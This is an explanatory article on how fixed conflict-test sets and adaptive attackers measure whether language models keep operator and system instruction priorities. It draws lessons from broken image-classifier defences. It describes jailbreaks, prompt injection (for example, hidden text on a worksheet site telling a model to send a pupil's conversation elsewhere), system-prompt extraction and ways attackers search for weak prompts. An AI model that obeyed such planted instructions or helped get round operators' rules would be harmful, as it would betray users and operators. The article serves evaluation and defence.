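# Fixed conflict tests and adaptive attackers in measuring whether language models keep their instruction priorities

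## Instruction priority, conflict tests and attackers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take their instructions as text, and the text in one conversation usually comes from several parties with different aims. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing rules for it, and customers type requests. The model may also read web pages, emails or files written by people neither the company nor the customer knows. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources to determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict.

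Developers train models to follow an order of priority among instructions, and they usually test this with a fixed set of conflicting prompts. Attackers, however, can try one prompt, read the refusal and then try another. It is still unclear how well a score on the fixed set predicts whether a model will keep its priorities against such attackers, which matters to any business that offers a public chatbot.

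### The roles, and a tutor that must not give the answer

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a tutoring chatbot. The operator, meaning the business or developer that deploys the model and writes its standing rules, tells the model to act as a maths tutor and to help without giving away the answer. A pupil then asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Replying "x = −1" would break the operator's rule. The chatbot could follow the rule and still help by factoring the left side into (x + 1)(x + 1) and asking which value of x makes that zero.

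Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role that records its source. In OpenAI's scheme, the system role is for messages from OpenAI itself, such as a safety policy. The developer role holds the operator's rules, here the ban on final answers. The user role holds whatever the pupil types. The tool role holds anything a program returns to the model, such as search results or the output of a calculation. System messages have the highest priority, followed by developer, user and tool messages.

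Many people call the operator's standing text the "system prompt", even where OpenAI's scheme would put it in a developer message. Users normally do not see it. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for models, warns that users may not know developer messages exist and may have different goals from the developer (OpenAI, 2025). It also explains that the application, never the model, sets the role labels. A pupil who claims to be the teacher is therefore still labelled a user. The model's training determines whether it goes by the label or the claim.

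### Where the order came from

The idea goes back to April 2024, when Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, traced several kinds of attack to models often giving an application developer's text the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Operating systems address that problem by giving programs different levels of access. Wallace and colleagues proposed similar levels for models, with system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party content. At that time, system messages came from the application's developer. OpenAI later kept the system role for itself and placed the developer role beneath it.

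Their training method depended on whether a lower-priority instruction was "aligned" or "misaligned" with the instructions above it. A pupil who asks the tutor for hints in Spanish gives an aligned instruction, which the model should follow, while a demand for the answer is misaligned. The researchers also counted a request as misaligned if it was merely unrelated to the job, such as asking a car-sales chatbot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. To teach the aligned case, they split composite requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as it would have replied to the whole request. For the misaligned case, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. The trained model withstood attacks much better, but it also refused or ignored some harmless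 requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a June 2026 paper, credits the 2024 work as the first training-based response to the problem.

An operating system enforces privileges in code, so a program cannot gain a permission by rewording its request. The comparison with language models is limited, since a model has only a learned tendency to respect the priority order. This matters for measurement because even a strong tendency can vary with wording, and attackers look for that variation.

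### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published its current statement of instruction priority on October 29, 2026, in a revised Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

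The revision changed less here than its new layout might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its priority order, "fundamentally unchanged". The 2025 version sets out that chain in full:

- Root: rules that come only from the Spec itself, and that no message can override.
- System: rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the user's age.
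- Developer: the operator's instructions.
- User: the end user's instructions.
- Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints from context.
- No authority: tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

The tutor's ban is a developer-level instruction, so OpenAI or the operator could lift it. Neither the pupil nor anything the model believes it has learned about the pupil can do so. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points to a principle in the new Spec that preferences inferred from context never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The ban therefore still applies even if the tutor has stored a note that this pupil likes short, direct answers.

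The Spec describes a target, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published some months earlier, explains why. Training may lag behind the text, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This is a problem for testing too, since a model may pass a test for the same unintended reasons.

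### The rule in symbols

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about a training dataset for the instruction hierarchy, turns the order of roles into a precise procedure. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable replies. The procedure starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest to lowest priority. At each role, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores that role's instructions and leaves the set unchanged.

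Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set that the i-th role allows, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ ≠ ∅

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

where ∩ picks out the replies that belong to both sets and ∅ is the empty set.

Suppose the system message in the tutoring case forbids only dangerous content. Then B₁ contains all harmless replies. The operator's ban narrows this to B₂, the harmless replies that do not state the solution. The pupil demands the solution, but no reply in B₂ states it, so the demand has no effect and B₃ equals B₂. If the pupil had instead asked for help in Spanish, some replies in B₂ would have met the request, and B₃ would consist of hints in Spanish.

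The formula is simpler than the behaviour OpenAI wants, and sometimes differs from it. Taken literally, the formula accepts or discards all of a role's instructions together. If a pupil asked for the answer in Spanish, the model would ignore the request for Spanish as well as the request for the answer. The 2025 Spec filters instructions one at a time, so the model would withhold the answer but still reply in Spanish.

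The formula has a larger gap when it comes to tool outputs. It gives an instruction on a web page authority whenever that instruction is compatible with all higher-level instructions, so a model could follow a planted request to add a link to some site if no higher role had ruled it out. The 2025 Spec closes this gap by giving tool outputs no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. Wallace and colleagues had already closed it by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

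A tutor that refuses to discuss algebra at all stays inside B₂ and so keeps the rule, but it is useless. Guo and colleagues therefore include tasks in which refusing a harmless request counts as a failure.

### Tests and scores

A conflict test is a prompt in which a lower-priority instruction contradicts a higher-priority one, and a check of which instruction the model followed. One example is Tutor Jailbreak, OpenAI's internal collection of conflict tests for tutoring. The operator's text contains the secret answer to a maths question, and the user tries to extract it. The model passes if its reply offers only hints.

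A short computer program can check whether a reply follows some rules, such as a ban on a particular word. Checking whether a tutor has given away an answer takes more judgment. A hint may reveal so much that only one step remains, and a tutor that confirms a pupil's correct guess has arguably given the answer away. Researchers often use a second language model to judge such cases, but that model also makes errors.

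The adherence score is the share of conflict tests in which the model kept the higher-priority instruction. A model that did so in 490 of 500 tests scores 98%. Guo and colleagues call essentially the same quantity "robustness".

Most published scores of this kind come from a static test set, a collection of conflict tests that the testers fix before they see the model under test and do not change in response to it. Such a set can still be difficult. Guo and colleagues built one of theirs by running an automated attacker against a held-out version of the model, letting the attacker revise its prompts based on the results, and then freezing the prompts. The prompts were therefore adapted to the held-out version rather than to the model that was later tested.

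An adaptive attacker, by contrast, is a person or program that changes its next attempt based on the target's design or earlier replies. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that break the rule. This figure means little unless the unit counted is stated. If a pupil fails 49 times and gets the answer on the 50th attempt, the success rate is 2% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by pupil. A related measure, success within k attempts, is the share of rules broken at least once when an attacker makes k attempts at each rule.

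### Who attacks, and with what

The pupil who wants the answer is attempting a jailbreak, which is a user's own effort to make a model do what its developer or operator forbids. Prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that a model reads, intended to make it act against its user or operator. For example, if the tutor had a search tool, a stranger could target the pupil by hiding text on a worksheet site that tells any model reading it to send the pupil's conversation to an outside address.

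Writers on the subject do not all use these terms in the same way. Wallace and colleagues would call the pupil's attempt a "direct" prompt injection and the stranger's an "indirect" one, and they reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on the safety behaviour that developers train into a model. Who the attacker is affects how widely a finding applies. Much of the strongest evidence about adaptive attackers concerns planted instructions, which the model has to disregard because they should have no authority at all. The tutor's task is subtler, because it must obey the pupil on nearly everything and refuse on one point.

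The two kinds of attacker also tend to have different resources, and an attack result is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had.

Knowing the rule helps an attacker design attacks against it. The automated attacker that Guo and colleagues built receives the higher-priority instructions word for word. A pupil normally sees none of the operator's text but can work out the gist from one or two refusals. Some attackers try to extract the hidden text first because, as Wallace and colleagues note, knowing it can help with other attacks.

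An attacker who can see the model's replies can learn from failed attempts. The pupil sees every reply, but a stranger who plants text on a web page may see nothing unless the attack has a visible effect, such as an email that arrives.

An attacker also benefits from a success signal, which is a reliable way to tell that the rule has been broken. Guo and colleagues' attacker gets a pass or fail verdict on each candidate prompt from the same program that grades the model. The pupils in this example have a rough equivalent, because they can put x = −1 back into the equation and see that it works. Someone trying to extract a confidential document might be unable to tell whether the model has leaked the real contents or made them up.

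Access to a model's internals is rarer. Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden reply more likely. The pupil can only type into a text box. But the weights of some models are available, and an attack developed on one of those may also work on a closed model, which researchers call transfer.

Time and money limit what an attacker can do. The usual measure of this limit is the query budget, the number of times an attacker may send input to the target. Guo and colleagues gave their automated attacker a fixed budget for each prompt. They also hired people to attack by hand and offered a bounty for each combination of model and task, usually $510, to be split among the successful attackers. A pupil has no bounty to win, but is motivated by homework that is due and may have a whole evening to try.

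Suppose the tutor's model keeps the operator's rule in 98% of a static test set, and a group of schools gives the tutor to several thousand pupils. If a thousand of them each made one attempt, exactly as difficult on average as the test prompts, about twenty would get the answer. In practice, many pupils will ask once and settle for a hint, which is probably easier for the model to resist than a typical test prompt. Others will keep trying for an hour and send whatever worked to the rest of the class. What does a 98% pass rate on fixed tests imply about a chatbot that thousands of people try to persuade to break its rules?

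## What a fixed set of conflict prompts measures

A 98% pass rate is an average over prompts that the testers chose. Its meaning for a public chatbot depends on which rules they picked, how they worded the requests, how they graded the replies and how they combined the grades. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) document each of these choices for IH-Benchmark, a test set from July 2026 that they used to compare 32 configurations of language models. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems and so has some interest in finding models insecure, though several models in their results come close to a perfect score.

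### From a rule to a score

Such a test starts with a rule. McCauley and colleagues sorted rules into 48 types, such as banning a particular word, confining the model to a single topic, or limiting what the model may do with a tool. In 20 of the types, as in the tutor example, a user contradicts the system message, which holds the operator's rules in this benchmark. In the other 28, an instruction planted in a tool's output interferes with what the user asked for.

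A program then fills in the conflicting request from a template. If the system message bans the word "example", a direct request asks the model to say it. An indirect request asks what "e.g." means and for a couple of examples, without mentioning the ban. Combining the rules with several wordings gave 499 conflicts between system and user and 1,824 between user and tool. Another 365 scenarios contain no conflict and serve as controls to check that a model can do the task at all, bringing the total to 2,688.

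Every scenario was run five times on every configuration, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each scenario contains a single user message, so the test does not include an attacker who reads a refusal and tries again.

A program grades most replies, but in 1,103 scenarios a judge model, GPT 5.6 Terra, decides questions such as whether a reply strayed onto a forbidden topic. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on all 300 replies used to check it. A pass means only that the tested model kept the rule, so in many scenarios a flat refusal passes. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had a model judge whether 10,000 passing replies from the tool scenarios also gave users what they had asked for. It rated 79% as fully completing the task and another 17% as substantially completing it.

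The last step, averaging, involves judgment. McCauley and colleagues average within each type of rule, then across the types in a category, then across categories, and finally across the two kinds of conflict. This stops a type with many prompts from dominating the result, but it also gives some prompts more weight than others. There are 15 prompts about revealing customer data and 15 about forbidden words, but customer data is one of two types in its category and forbidden words is one of six, so a failure on a customer data prompt lowers the score three times as much as a failure on a forbidden words prompt. The researchers say their weights do not reflect the priorities of any particular application. The tutor's operator, who cares about one rule above all, would want very different weights.

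Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4 at its medium reasoning setting. The mean across configurations was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when a tool's output contradicted the user. On the controls, the means were 96.6% and 98.3% respectively, so most models could do the tasks when nothing conflicted. A model could score well on one kind of conflict and much worse on the other. For example, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the conflict came from the user and 61.2% when it came from a tool's output.

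The type of rule mattered at least as much. Models kept to a single permitted topic 97.1% of the time on average but obeyed a ban on calling any tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator whose main rule is a tool ban would learn little from the overall figure.

### How far wording moves the score

In each of 99 cases, McCauley and colleagues also worded the operator's rule at three levels of strictness without changing the rule itself. Mean compliance was 78.3% with the plain version, which only states the rule. It rose to 93.2% with the strengthened version, which adds instructions to the model, including one to ignore attempts to override the rule. It fell to 85.0% with the strictest version, which also prescribes the exact refusal the model must give. That drop is hard to interpret, because a model that kept the rule but refused in its own words would fail.

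Direct requests were slightly easier to resist than indirect ones, at 85.8% against 83.1%. A plausible reason is that a direct request makes the conflict obvious, while an indirect one looks like an ordinary question. The averages hide a good deal of variation between models, as these figures for conflicts between system and user show:

| Configuration | Plain rule | Strengthened rule | Direct request | Indirect request |
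|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 84.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 83.1% |

Adding a few clauses to the system message more than doubled Qwen 3 235B's score. A tester who wrote firm rules would have reported a much safer model than one who wrote plain rules, even though neither had made a mistake.

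The wording of the request, which an attacker controls, also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, varied how strictly the higher-priority instruction and the conflicting one were worded. On a text-generation task, models averaged 50.6 points out of 100 when the higher-priority instruction was strict and the conflicting one mild, and 10.4 when this was reversed. If the models had followed priority alone, the wording should not have affected their scores.

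### The same model on other tests

IHEval contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, including formatting, translation, guarding a password and using tools. Its main strength is that Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same task in three forms: as one ordinary message, as several messages that agree, and as several that conflict. Programs graded all the replies. Comparing the scores separates a model that ignores priorities from one that is bad at the task. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 92.3 on the ordinary version and 14.0 under conflict. GPT-4o did best of the 13 models tested, but its score still fell from 91.9 to 70.0.

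In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate obedience from a model's own preferences, since a model that prefers to write in English will seem obedient whenever the operator's rule calls for English. They combined 100 simple writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting demands, such as English or French, and gave each demand the higher priority in turn, producing 1,200 test prompts. The six models tested followed only the higher-priority demand in an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, although they met a single demand 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. Adding a sentence saying that the model must always follow the rule raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simpler prompts.

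Both of these sets use rather artificial rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, started from 14 system prompts based on ones that people wrote for real assistants. They wrote 239 test cases by hand, only some of which conflict with the system prompt. They added 504 more that try to distract the model with examples of unrelated tasks, and also ran four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o graded the replies in the new sets and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 134. The 6% disagreement is noticeable for a test meant to distinguish models that score in the nineties.

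Three of these groups tested GPT-4o under conflict. It averaged 40.8% in *Control Illusion*, scored 70.0 in IHEval and reached 85.7% on the system-over-user part of IH-Benchmark. The groups may have used different versions of the model, and their scores do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, the 45-point spread suggests that an adherence score depends about as much on the test as on the model. A claim that a model "follows the instruction hierarchy 86% of the time" is unclear unless it names the test.

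### What fixed tests do well

Fixed tests are still useful, partly because they are cheap. One evaluation on the whole of IH-Benchmark cost about $16 for GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning and $3 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The results are also repeatable, with a standard deviation in the overall score of at most 2.5 percentage points across the five runs for every configuration. Because every model receives the same prompts, a large difference in score reflects a difference between the models. Comparisons are harder with an adaptive attacker, which sends different prompts to each model.

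These qualities suit a developer checking whether a new version is worse than the last. OpenAI says it uses its fixed tests for deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly to check for such regressions. These checks can also raise false or unexplained alarms. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. Both examples concern safety behaviour rather than instruction priority, but the same reasoning should apply to conflict tests.

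Fixed tests are also well suited to measuring failures with users who are not attacking. *A Closer Look at System Message Robustness*, the workshop version of the Berkeley study by Mu, Lu and colleagues, distinguishes attacks from "unforced errors", in which a model breaks the operator's rule in reply to a harmless query. These errors can be common. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues put between one and 20 rules into the system prompt of an adventure game, with no conflict and no attacker. Every model they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts in their collection contained about five rules on average. For an operator with a long list of rules and mostly cooperative customers, a fixed test with realistic requests may well catch the most frequent failures.

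### Saturation and training on the test

A fixed test becomes less informative as models improve. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual pattern, called saturation, in which a test stops distinguishing the best models from each other once enough models score above 90%.

 

Conflict tests are approaching saturation. In February 2025, Mu and colleagues wrote that leading commercial models were "not yet close to saturation" on their benchmarks. By March 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that a trained version of GPT-5 Mini had saturated one of OpenAI's internal static tests for prompt injection. In IH-Benchmark, 14 of the 32 configurations score above 90% on conflicts between system and user, and five score 100.0% on direct requests once the operator's rule is strengthened. Once a model scores 100%, the test can detect a decline but not further improvement.

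A high score can also come from training on the test. Testers publish their prompts so that others can check and reuse them, and published text tends to end up in training data. When *BeyondBench* (2025) trained a small Qwen model directly on two public mathematics tests, its scores rose from 83.2% to 99.1% on one and from 52.4% to 97.8% on the other. The training was deliberate, so these gains show how much contamination can raise scores but not how much contamination usually occurs.

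Some evidence on contamination comes from detectors, which are separate programs that try to flag attacks before a chatbot acts on them. *Gate AI* (2026) judges that the well-known public collections of prompt injections "almost certainly" appear in the training data of the models on which modern detectors are built. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. The second test measured the detection of harmful content, which is a somewhat different task, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found a much smaller effect in its own detector, which caught 80.6% of attacks before a contaminated category was removed and 78.4% after. It is less clear how far contamination inflates the scores of chat models on conflict tests.

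Fresh prompts help only partly. *BeyondBench* generates new problems for each evaluation, but training on one batch raised the Qwen model's score on another from 36.1% to 57.4%. Some of that gain presumably reflects real skill. A model trained on prompts from IH-Benchmark's templates might likewise learn to handle those templates without memorising any single prompt.

However, a model can improve on a public test without having seen it. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on conflicts in which the system message and the user's message each ask the model to transform the text of the other. Although these prompts looked nothing like ordinary chatbot use, the models improved on four public benchmarks, including IHEval and IH-Benchmark. Their performance under conflict, relative to their performance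 without it, rose by 34.3 points for one model and 19.4 for the other. This is good evidence that a model can learn something general about priority.

### What 499 passes would prove

A model that passed all 499 of IH-Benchmark's conflicts between system and user could still have a true failure rate above zero, because it might have passed by luck. If it fails on a share p of such prompts, its chance of passing all 499 is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁹, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.006. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 0.6%, or roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

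The same arithmetic applies to small tests that report no failures. Mu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.00% for one of their trained models on a set of prompt injections, without a confidence interval. The percentages in their table are all consistent with a total of 330 attacks, which would put the upper bound on the true rate at about 0.9%. They measured that same rate for another version of the model, so the test is only weak evidence that the first version is safer.

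The bound of 0.6% assumes that the 499 prompts are independent, but they come from only 20 types of rule, and 297 of them are the same 99 cases at three levels of strictness. A model that passes one version of a case will probably pass the others. If the set carried only as much information as 100 independent prompts, the bound would be about 3%. If success depended entirely on the type of rule, there would be only 20 independent results and the bound would be about 14%. The correct bound is presumably between 0.6% and 14%, but the published averages are not enough to narrow it further.

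Repeated runs do not solve this problem because they add no new scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% in every category of conflict between user and tool, over 1,824 scenarios and five runs. The repeats only make it more certain that the model handles those scenarios.

More importantly, any such bound covers only prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Pupils do not draw their messages from HiddenLayer's templates, so the bound could be too high or too low for them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes a similar point about OpenAI's published attack rates, which measure the share of attempts that succeed in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

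### The average and the worst prompt

Let f(x) be the probability that prompt x breaks the rule. A static test with n prompts estimates their average failure rate,

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

while an attacker is looking for the largest value of f(x) among all the prompts they could write. The average places almost no limit on that maximum.

Two hypothetical AI tutors could have the same 98% adherence score on 500 prompts but differ in how easily a pupil can exploit them. The first always gives away the answer on ten of the prompts and never on the other 490. The second has a 2% chance of giving it away on each of the 500. A pupil who finds one of the ten bad prompts can use it to get every answer from the first tutor and can share it with friends. No prompt in the set works reliably on the second tutor, so the pupil has to keep trying. Testers could tell the two apart by running each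 prompt many times and publishing the results for each one. McCauley and colleagues say they will release their raw results after peer review.

Their data give a small indication of how much an attacker gains by choosing the prompt. They presented each planted instruction in four ways within the tool's output. For the 12 configurations they report in most detail, compliance averages 66.5% over the four presentations. If an attacker used the most effective presentation against each model, average compliance would fall to 59.7%. For Nova 2 Lite, it would fall from 32.6% to 12.4%. The best choice differs between models: the presentation that lowered compliance most on average was the least effective one against the reasoning version of Grok 4.20. An attacker would therefore have to find out what works on each model, and here they could choose from only four options, all fixed in advance.

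A real attacker can write prompts that no tester thought of. Chen and colleagues did not test their models against prompts optimised to defeat them, and they cite five earlier studies of the instruction hierarchy that also relied on fixed tests. They write that it "remains unknown" whether their gains would survive such attacks.

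## What a decade of broken image-classifier defences taught

Chen and colleagues leave open whether good results on fixed tests hold up against an attacker who adapts. Image-recognition researchers have long faced the same question. For years they proposed defences and reported high scores, and other researchers broke the defences soon afterwards. Much of the case against relying on fixed tests for language models comes from that experience.

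### Adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns each picture a category, such as "truck", from a fixed list. In 2013, two research teams showed that an attacker could change a classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Studies usually limit how much the attacker may change. A common limit allows each colour value of each pixel to move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change this small should leave the subject obvious, so the correct label stays the same and any other label is an error. Let S be the set of permitted changes. An attack on a picture x with the correct label y succeeds if it finds a change δ in S for which the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y.

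Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change in S. It is still an average over pictures, but it uses the worst case for each picture, which a static set of conflict tests leaves out.

Checking every permitted change is impractical for large networks, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. Most attacks use the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack repeatedly changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. PGD requires the network's weights, and most of the studies below assume that the attacker has them.

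### Three rounds of broken defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten defences that detect adversarial examples and evaded all of them. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detector too, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

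Some of the detectors had looked good partly because the original attacks were weak. One caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, still not tailored to the detector, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector relied on a statistical difference that disappeared on colour photographs. The difference came from a quirk of the digit dataset, where the border pixels are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them.

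The detector that held up best added randomness to the network and checked whether its answers stayed the same. It caught 60% of the altered pictures from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They then reformulated the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly good defence.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much more robust. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them. The researchers got around this by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the defence's random choices. They broke six of the seven defences completely and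 one partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers had dismissed an attack covering many random choices as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They used well-known techniques to defeat all thirteen recent defences they picked, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

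An attack could defeat a defence without reducing its accuracy to zero. One defence's accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely to fall much further. But they found that most of the thirteen defences did nothing to improve robustness.

### Why one test missed the weakness

One of the thirteen defences combined several networks and trained them to differ in how they ranked the wrong answers. Its designers hoped that an altered image that fooled one network would not fool the rest, and they reported 48.4% accuracy under attack.

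They had tried many attacks, but three of these were close variants of the gradient method described above, and each took only ten steps. Each step was a tenth of the permitted change, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if all ten steps pushed it the same way. Some of the attacks started from a random point, and a pixel that began on the wrong side could not get all the way across. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had simply stopped too early. They strengthened the test in stages:

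| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original test, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three tries per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the surviving pictures | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference. The figure settled at 10%, which reflected only the most this attack could do in a single try, but a careful tester could have taken it as the defence's true robustness. A set of conflict tests built from a few templates could mislead a tester in the same way.

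### What held up

The most durable defence was a method of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the training process. Their method, a form of adversarial training, looks for the network weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L measures the network's error. For each batch of training pictures, PGD first searches for the permitted changes that cause the largest error in the network as it currently stands. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered pictures. As the network changes, the attack changes with it.

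On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the network Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

The attack used in training had to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a one-step attack with a large permitted change, the networks learned to handle that attack but showed no robustness to PGD. Athalye and colleagues found a related problem in a defence that combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels. Its designers had trained and tested it with a fairly weak attack and reported 80% accuracy. A better attack cut this to 30%, less than Mądry and colleagues' method achieved without the new encoding.

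Weak testing was common enough that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, and a model fails on a picture if any attack succeeds. They applied it to 49 published models whose outputs involved no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

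Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, but attacks designed by hand can be stronger. One defence altered the network so that tiny changes to a picture caused large jumps in its output. The defence's designers reported an accuracy of about 50%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for the defence reduced it to 0.16%, although the two teams may have attacked slightly different versions.

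RobustBench, a public leaderboard, combines the two approaches. It runs AutoAttack on each model, invites outsiders to try tailored attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). It excludes some types of defence that no standard attack can test reliably, including any with random outputs. In 2021 its best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and finds that robust models remain substantially less accurate on ordinary pictures than models trained without regard to attacks.

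### An upper limit on robustness

This history led to a rule about what a test can prove. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack works. If R is a model's true robust accuracy on a set of pictures and R(A) is its accuracy under attack A, then

R ≤ R(A)

for every permitted attack A. A successful attack shows that a defence is broken. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and no number of failures can show that the defence is unbreakable. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, "it is possible to build a non-robust defense that prevents that attack". Passing yesterday's attacks is therefore weak evidence, especially if the designers had those attacks in mind.

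Only a mathematical proof can give a lower limit on robust accuracy. For one model trained on handwritten digits, a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack leaves it at 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. The gap is rarely this small. Croce and colleagues note that proofs often underestimate robustness considerably, particularly when the designers did not train the model with a proof in mind.

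The rule applies directly to conflict tests. Suppose a model faces a few prompts against each of 100 operator rules and keeps 98 of the rules every time. The test shows that the other two can be broken, but it doesn't show whether the 98 are all secure or whether a better attacker could break every one of them.

### How far the comparison holds for language

Attacks on image classifiers had a clear limit on how much the image could be changed, a reliable way to search within that limit and an obvious definition of success. Attacks on language models generally lack all three. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes robustness harder to achieve and to measure. They point out that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr,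 helped to break many of the image defences.

The missing limit matters for training as well as testing. Mądry and colleagues could train against the worst change in S because they had defined S. A pupil talking to the maths tutor can type anything, at any length, over as many messages as the chatbot allows. Developers have since used attackers to train models to keep their instruction priorities, but there is no agreed set of prompts that this training should cover.

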